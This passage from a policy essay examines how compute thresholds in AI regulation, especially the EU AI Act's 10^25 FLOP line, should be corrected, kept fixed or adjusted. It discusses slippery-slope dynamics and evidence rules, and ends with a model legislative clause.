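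The computer export limits of the 1990s moved in a direction that didn't match their target. The government kept raising them to follow the market, even though the danger was fixed. The EU's threshold has a similar tension. The AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the number, which suggests lowering it, but its comparative definition of high-impact capabilities suggests raising it.

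A threshold set for a particular danger can still be raised if that danger shrinks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives two reasons for raising one, that people have developed adequate protection or that models of a certain size have proved safe. A large number of models above the threshold isn't a reason to raise it, but it may be a reason to make the duties cheaper to meet or to hire more inspectors.

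A rising threshold should follow the most capable models rather than a forecast of their compute. If legislators had scheduled a 4.5-fold rise each year from 10^25 FLOP in 2023, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been well below the threshold. Setting the threshold by developer, or by rank on a capability index, avoids this mistake.

Two thresholds would probably work best. The first would fall over time and apply duties that cost little to meet, such as a short set of tests for known dangers, to a growing number of models. The second, either relative or based on the developer, would apply more demanding duties to the few companies at the frontier. Once a graduate student can afford to train a model above the falling threshold, the regulator will have to rely more on defences that work no matter who has the model, such as the more resilient infrastructure that Ball and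 Ramakrishnan recommend.

The two thresholds could also use steps, margins and extra indicators. The table shows how each device does against the five kinds of erosion.

| Device | Drift | Arrival | Lost resolution | Bunching | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or slopes | Makes each error cheaper, but not rarer | Lets duties begin gently | Helps only if steps are wider than the measurement error | Helps if a step costs less than ducking it | Little help |
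| Margins and early warnings | Buy time until drift uses them up | Help most here, unless progress jumps | Allow for measurement error, but not for a saturated test | Reveal clusters if developers must report | Help if the margin allows for later improvements |
| Two indicators joined by "and" | Adds misses, but limits false alarms | Little help | Fails if either measure fails | Makes ducking cheaper | Adds ways to escape |
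| Two indicators joined by "or" | Helps if one indicator holds up | Helps if one indicator is already within reach | Helps if one measure still separates models | Makes ducking dearer | Helps if one indicator covers the new route |
| Indexed line | Helps most here, even with a poor estimate of g | Little help | No help | Little help | No help |
| Line relative to the frontier | Keeps up with new systems, but loses a fixed danger | Always has some models above it | Fails when the top models tie | Harder to aim at, since it depends on rivals | No help if it counts only compute |
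| Line on the developer | Slower to go out of date, but misses cheap imitators | Applies to large developers at once | Doesn't need to rank models | Firms may split up | Helps within covered companies, but not outside them |

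## Who may move a threshold, and the case for keeping it fixed

Any threshold will sometimes be wrong, so somebody needs the power to correct it. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can contest how the threshold treats its own model. The European Commission can add a model that the threshold misses, or change the threshold itself for everyone.

### How the EU can correct its line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but this presumption is *rebuttable*. Under Article 52, the developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception and, because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the heavier duties apply.

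The Commission has to show that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations belongs in the category. It may *designate* the model if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the category. According to the text of Article 51 on the European Commission's site, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

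The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself by a *delegated act*, a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have at least three months to object, and either can block the change.

| Means | What it corrects | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | One false alarm | The developer |
| Designation | One miss | The Commission |
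| Delegated act | The number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| New legislation | Anything, including the target | Parliament and the Council |

Correcting cases one at a time takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the developers of several dozen models all contested the presumption, the unit would have little time for anything else.

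Designation also requires the Commission to notice the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to report that its model might be dangerous. The scientific panel could help, but its members took office only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has contributed questions to official inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November the panel was still discussing the scope of its first projects.

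Raising the number would avoid some of this work, and the Commission has been under pressure since 2025 to revise it. That summer, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one easier to use than Article 52. The Commission planned to brief governments that September on how it would update the threshold. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and in early December the number was still 10^25.

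Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it has no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary. It can therefore leave an outdated threshold in place for years without clearly breaking the law.

Officials can also move a threshold without changing its number, by changing how developers count compute. The Act's chapter on *General-purpose AI models* lets the Commission set the measurement and calculation methods for what developers put in their technical documentation. For example, if a distilled model's total had to include the compute used to train its teacher model, many small models would exceed 10^25 FLOP. A law meant to keep a threshold fixed therefore has to fix the counting rules too.

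### Reviews, expiry dates and anti-avoidance rules

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for reviewing its threshold, but only the legislature can change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that a new definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could check. This arrangement should reveal drift better than the EU's, but the EU could act faster once it decided to.

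A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This pushes legislators to reconsider the law, but it also lets opponents win just by delaying. The American ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, ended after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. The ban relied on a proxy: it covered many rifles only if they had at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor, and manufacturers sold similar rifles without them. Congress could have considered whether the list worked separately from whether to restrict such guns at all, but the expiry date combined the two questions, and the restriction ended along with the faulty proxy.

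Sunset clauses can be less strict. The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Tax law often backs its precise rules with a broad standard, to deal with people who obey the rules while defeating their purpose. Since 2013, Britain's general anti-abuse rule has let the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. The authority has to prove this, and must ask an independent panel for its opinion before cancelling the benefit. The rule does not affect someone who puts savings into a tax-free account.

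An AI law could similarly add back any operations that a developer left out of the count mainly to stay under the threshold, unless leaving them out made the model less dangerous. This rule would apply to a company that split one training run between two subsidiaries, but not to one that trained a weaker model to avoid the duties.

An anti-avoidance rule would not apply to a developer who found a more efficient training method, and it shouldn't, because efficiency isn't avoidance, even when it brings a dangerous model below the threshold. The rule therefore helps with gaming but doesn't address drift, so the regulator still needs a way to move the threshold.

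### The case for a line that doesn't move

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that rivals can often coordinate on a conspicuous limit without any formal agreement. "No nuclear weapons" is a much stronger limit of this kind than "no nuclear weapons above ten kilotons", because nobody could say why the cutoff should be ten and not fifteen. A threshold can help rivals hold back only if each expects the others to do the same.

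Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to prepare for a training run that the current limit forbids. Holding back is worth 10 to a company if its rival never passes that limit, and nothing if the rival does. Preparing is worth 6 either way. If each company is 80% sure that its rival will respect the limit, holding back is worth 8 on average, so both hold back. Now suppose each also sees a 30% chance that regulators will raise the limit, in which case its rival would legally pass the current one. Holding back is now worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6, so both prepare. Once they have expensive new data centres, both start asking for a higher limit, which makes the change they expected more likely.

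This argument is strongest for bans and for limits among competitors. It is a problem for OpenAI's idea of evolving limits, since a developer who expects the next limit soon has a strong reason to prepare for it. It matters much less for the EU's threshold, because developers may cross it if they take on extra duties.

A fixed line is also easy to police. An inspector doesn't have to find out which number applied when a training run began, or what happens if the number changed halfway through. As Warnock said of embryos, everyone can count up to 14. But counting operations inside a private data centre is harder than counting days, and a fixed number doesn't ensure that developers report the count honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.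 They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute.

Companies also need to plan. They may order chips and electricity years before a training run, and a new threshold could change the legal duties on a half-trained model. Carey's criticism of "systemic risk" as a flexible but uncertain category strengthens this point. If nobody can say exactly what the law targets, developers may be able to rely only on the number.

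Every revision also gives the regulated companies a chance to help write it, and they usually know more about the technology than the officials do. When the American government raised its computer export limit in 2002, it relied on industry forecasts that turned out to be exaggerated. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute as an imperfect measure for now but also asks for an alternative based on capabilities. There are good reasons to want one, but if developers could choose between the two tests, they would need to pass only the easier one.

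### Why one change can lead to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later choose B, which you oppose. This can happen even when A doesn't logically imply B and there is a good distinction between them, because other people may not respect that distinction.

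Roughly, A is worth supporting if its benefit is greater than the harm of B multiplied by how much A raises the chance of B. Suppose raising a threshold would bring benefits worth 5, and eventually removing it would do harm worth 100. The increase is not worth supporting if it makes removal more than five percentage points more likely. People who agree about the first change can therefore vote differently because they disagree about what it will lead to.

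Several of Volokh's mechanisms apply to numerical thresholds:

- People ignore small changes. Voters and journalists have limited time, and the sixth step in a series is hardly news. Six increases of 50% each would raise a threshold more than elevenfold.
- People like compromises. In an experiment that Volokh describes, 50% of people chose a mid-priced camera over a cheap one, but 72% chose it when the shop also offered an expensive one. Once a limit on embryo research has moved from 14 days to 28, a proposal for 42 may look moderate next to one for 56.
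- A change can create its own supporters. Companies that a higher threshold frees from safety duties will build their businesses around the exemption and lobby to keep it.
- Winning makes a movement look strong. Legislators can't measure a lobby's power directly, so they judge it partly by its last result.
- People misread the outcome. The officials who raised a threshold will want to find that it did no harm, and a quiet year will seem to confirm it.

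The last mechanism is especially worrying for rare disasters. Suppose raising the threshold doubles the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 4%. The first year still has a 96% chance of passing without one, compared with 98% under the old threshold, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a quiet year. Even ten quiet years in a row would have a 66% chance under the higher threshold, against 82% under the lower one.

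Volokh also notes that when a law is easy to evade, its supporters can push for further steps by presenting them as closing loopholes. Companies that fear ever stricter rules might therefore do better with an anti-avoidance standard from the start than with a new amendment after each evasion.

He doesn't think these risks justify opposing every first step. Creating a police force could in principle lead to a police state, but societies need police and accept the risk. If voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had simple enough preferences, slippery slopes would be unlikely, because if B was unpopular before A, it would be just as unpopular afterwards. And people who change their minds after seeing A's effects may simply have learned something, as when someone comes to accept longer embryo research because it explained some miscarriages, though opponents may call this desensitisation.

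An argument that can be used to defend any status quo is also suspicious. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another article on slippery slopes, observes that people use such arguments to oppose changes of all kinds, and that both sides of the abortion debate have done so. The argument supports keeping 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in California equally well, so it can't show that either number was a good choice.

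### What happened to lines that moved

The EU's deadlines fit Volokh's account fairly well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes how standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for technical standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission extended the deadline to August, and the standards bodies missed that too. Legislators then postponed the rules, partly because the standards weren't ready, and the last of the rules won't apply until August 2028. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

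The repeated increases in the computer export limits of the 1990s are weaker evidence of a slippery slope than they seem. Faster computers would have pushed the government to raise each limit even if it had never raised one before. A slippery slope would require an earlier increase to have made a later one more likely. The AI chip limits have also moved in both directions, getting stricter in 2023 and looser in 2026 as the government's aims changed.

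Volokh has a better historical example from Prohibition. In 1923 New York repealed its state law against alcohol, only four years after the states ratified the national ban with overwhelming support. According to a history he quotes, the repeal gave opponents of Prohibition a "tremendous psychological lift", because it was the first defeat for a dry movement that had seemed invincible. National repeal followed in 1933, but the Depression also had a good deal to do with that, so it's hard to say how much New York contributed.

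A first change can also make the next one harder. *Sticky Slopes* (Schraub, 2013) describes cases in which a movement's victory blocked its further goals. In 2021 the ISSCR replaced its ban on growing embryos past 14 days with case-by-case review, but Britain's limit hasn't changed. The ISSCR's decision didn't start a quick slide, though this doesn't show that it held Britain back.

Companies have often changed their safety policies, and some of the changes loosened earlier promises. The company that writes a trigger also benefits from loosening it. The British embryo limit can change only if Parliament passes a law, in public, over the objections of people who care deeply about it. There are too few cases to be confident, but how easily a threshold can be changed seems to matter more than whether it has been changed before. This supports taking care over the procedure for changing a threshold,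 but only weakly supports never moving it.

### Letting the number move without losing the line

A fixed threshold on training compute also doesn't keep the level of danger it allows constant. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold left unchanged for three years becomes 27 times looser, without a vote or even a proposal that opponents could resist. People who fear gradual loosening should worry about this kind most. The 14-day rule doesn't drift in this way, so the case for keeping its number permanent is much stronger.

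Legislators can instead fix the target and the procedure for setting the threshold, and let the threshold itself change. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England changes interest rates to meet it without changing the target. A legislature could similarly specify the danger that concerns it and require a regulator to reset the compute threshold by a published method. The EU has not quite done this, because its comparative definition of high-impact capabilities makes the target move too.

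A regulator should also need more evidence to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. Suppose missing a dangerous model is eleven times as bad as burdening a harmless one. The regulator should then cover a group of models whenever more than 1 in 12 of them is dangerous. Before exempting a group, it should be confident that the share is lower than that. If it tests models from the group at random and finds none dangerous, it needs 35 such results to be 95% confident.

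To tighten the threshold, the regulator could reasonably act on much less evidence, such as finding that two out of ten models just below the line are dangerous. If the true share of dangerous models were exactly 1 in 12, it would still find at least two in a sample of ten about a fifth of the time. That is weak evidence by scientific standards, but tightening the threshold by mistake would do little harm.

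Such a rule could push the threshold ever lower, because it makes tightening easy and loosening hard. Developers who are covered for no good reason should therefore keep the right to rebut the presumption, and the law can set a floor for the threshold. Whether a change counts as loosening also depends on efficiency. If efficiency has tripled, halving the threshold still leaves the rule looser than it was.

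Regulators should publish what evidence would justify changing a threshold before anyone asks for a change. Volokh suggests that people who fear the next step should insist on a sound system of evaluation while legislators are still debating the first step, because that is when they have the most bargaining power. Officials who have announced that 35 clean tests would justify a higher threshold will find it harder to accept twelve when a lobbyist presses them. Companies will also know what they would have to show.

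Some conduct is best banned outright, without a threshold. For instance, the AI Act forbids building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The ban applies to the conduct itself, so a more efficient algorithm doesn't weaken it, though courts may still disagree about what "indiscriminately" covers. Legislators added two paragraphs of new bans in 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

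Firm bans can also make other rules easier to adjust. Volokh argues that a secure constitutional right lets people accept small restrictions, because they know courts will block the large ones. Similarly, opponents of a higher compute threshold might accept it more readily if the law separately banned the uses of AI they fear most.

### A model clause

The last choice is which default applies if the regulator misses its review, as the EU's standards bodies missed their deadlines. Under any default, someone benefits from delay.

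| If nobody completes the review | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|
| The number stays the same | Developers whose efficient models slip under it |
| The law expires | Anyone who opposes the law |
| The number falls by a set amount | Anyone who wants stricter rules |

A falling number seems best for a compute threshold because it roughly offsets drift and gives both developers and an overworked regulator a reason to finish the review. The number needs a floor, or a few years of missed reviews would subject university laboratories to the rules. With a floor of 10^24 operations, the smallest training run that could be covered would cost about $2 million at $3 per chip-hour.

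The yearly test takes the most work. Testing 35 models a year would mean about one model for each member of the Commission's evaluation unit. The clause below uses the EU's number but targets a single, fixed danger, and its other figures are illustrations.

1. These duties exist because some AI models could significantly help a person with basic technical training to cause mass deaths. Only the legislature may change this purpose.
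2. The duties apply to every model whose training used more than 10^25 operations. The regulator publishes a list of what counts, and must treat any change to the list as a change to the number.
3. A developer may show that a model above the number lacks the dangerous ability. The regulator may show that a model below it has the ability, and the duties then apply. The regulator publishes its reasons in both cases.
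4. If a developer leaves operations out of the count mainly to stay below the number, they still count, unless leaving them out made the model less dangerous.
5. By 1 March each year, the regulator tests at least 35 models just below the number, or all of them if there are fewer. It chooses models built in different ways and publishes how many had the ability.
6. If more than 1 in 12 had the ability, the regulator lowers the number to cover them. If the dangerous models share a feature that a count of operations misses, it adds a second test for that feature instead.
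7. The regulator may raise the number only after testing at least 35 models between the old number and the new one and finding none with the ability. The legislature then has three months to object.
8. A number changed under rule 6 or 7 applies to training that begins at least six months after the regulator publishes it. Until then, the regulator may use rule 3 for urgent cases.
9. If the regulator hasn't published its results by 1 March, the number falls to a third of its current level for training that begins after 1 April. It falls by the same proportion after each further year without results, but never below 10^24. When the regulator publishes the results, the earlier number returns unless rule 6 requires a lower one.
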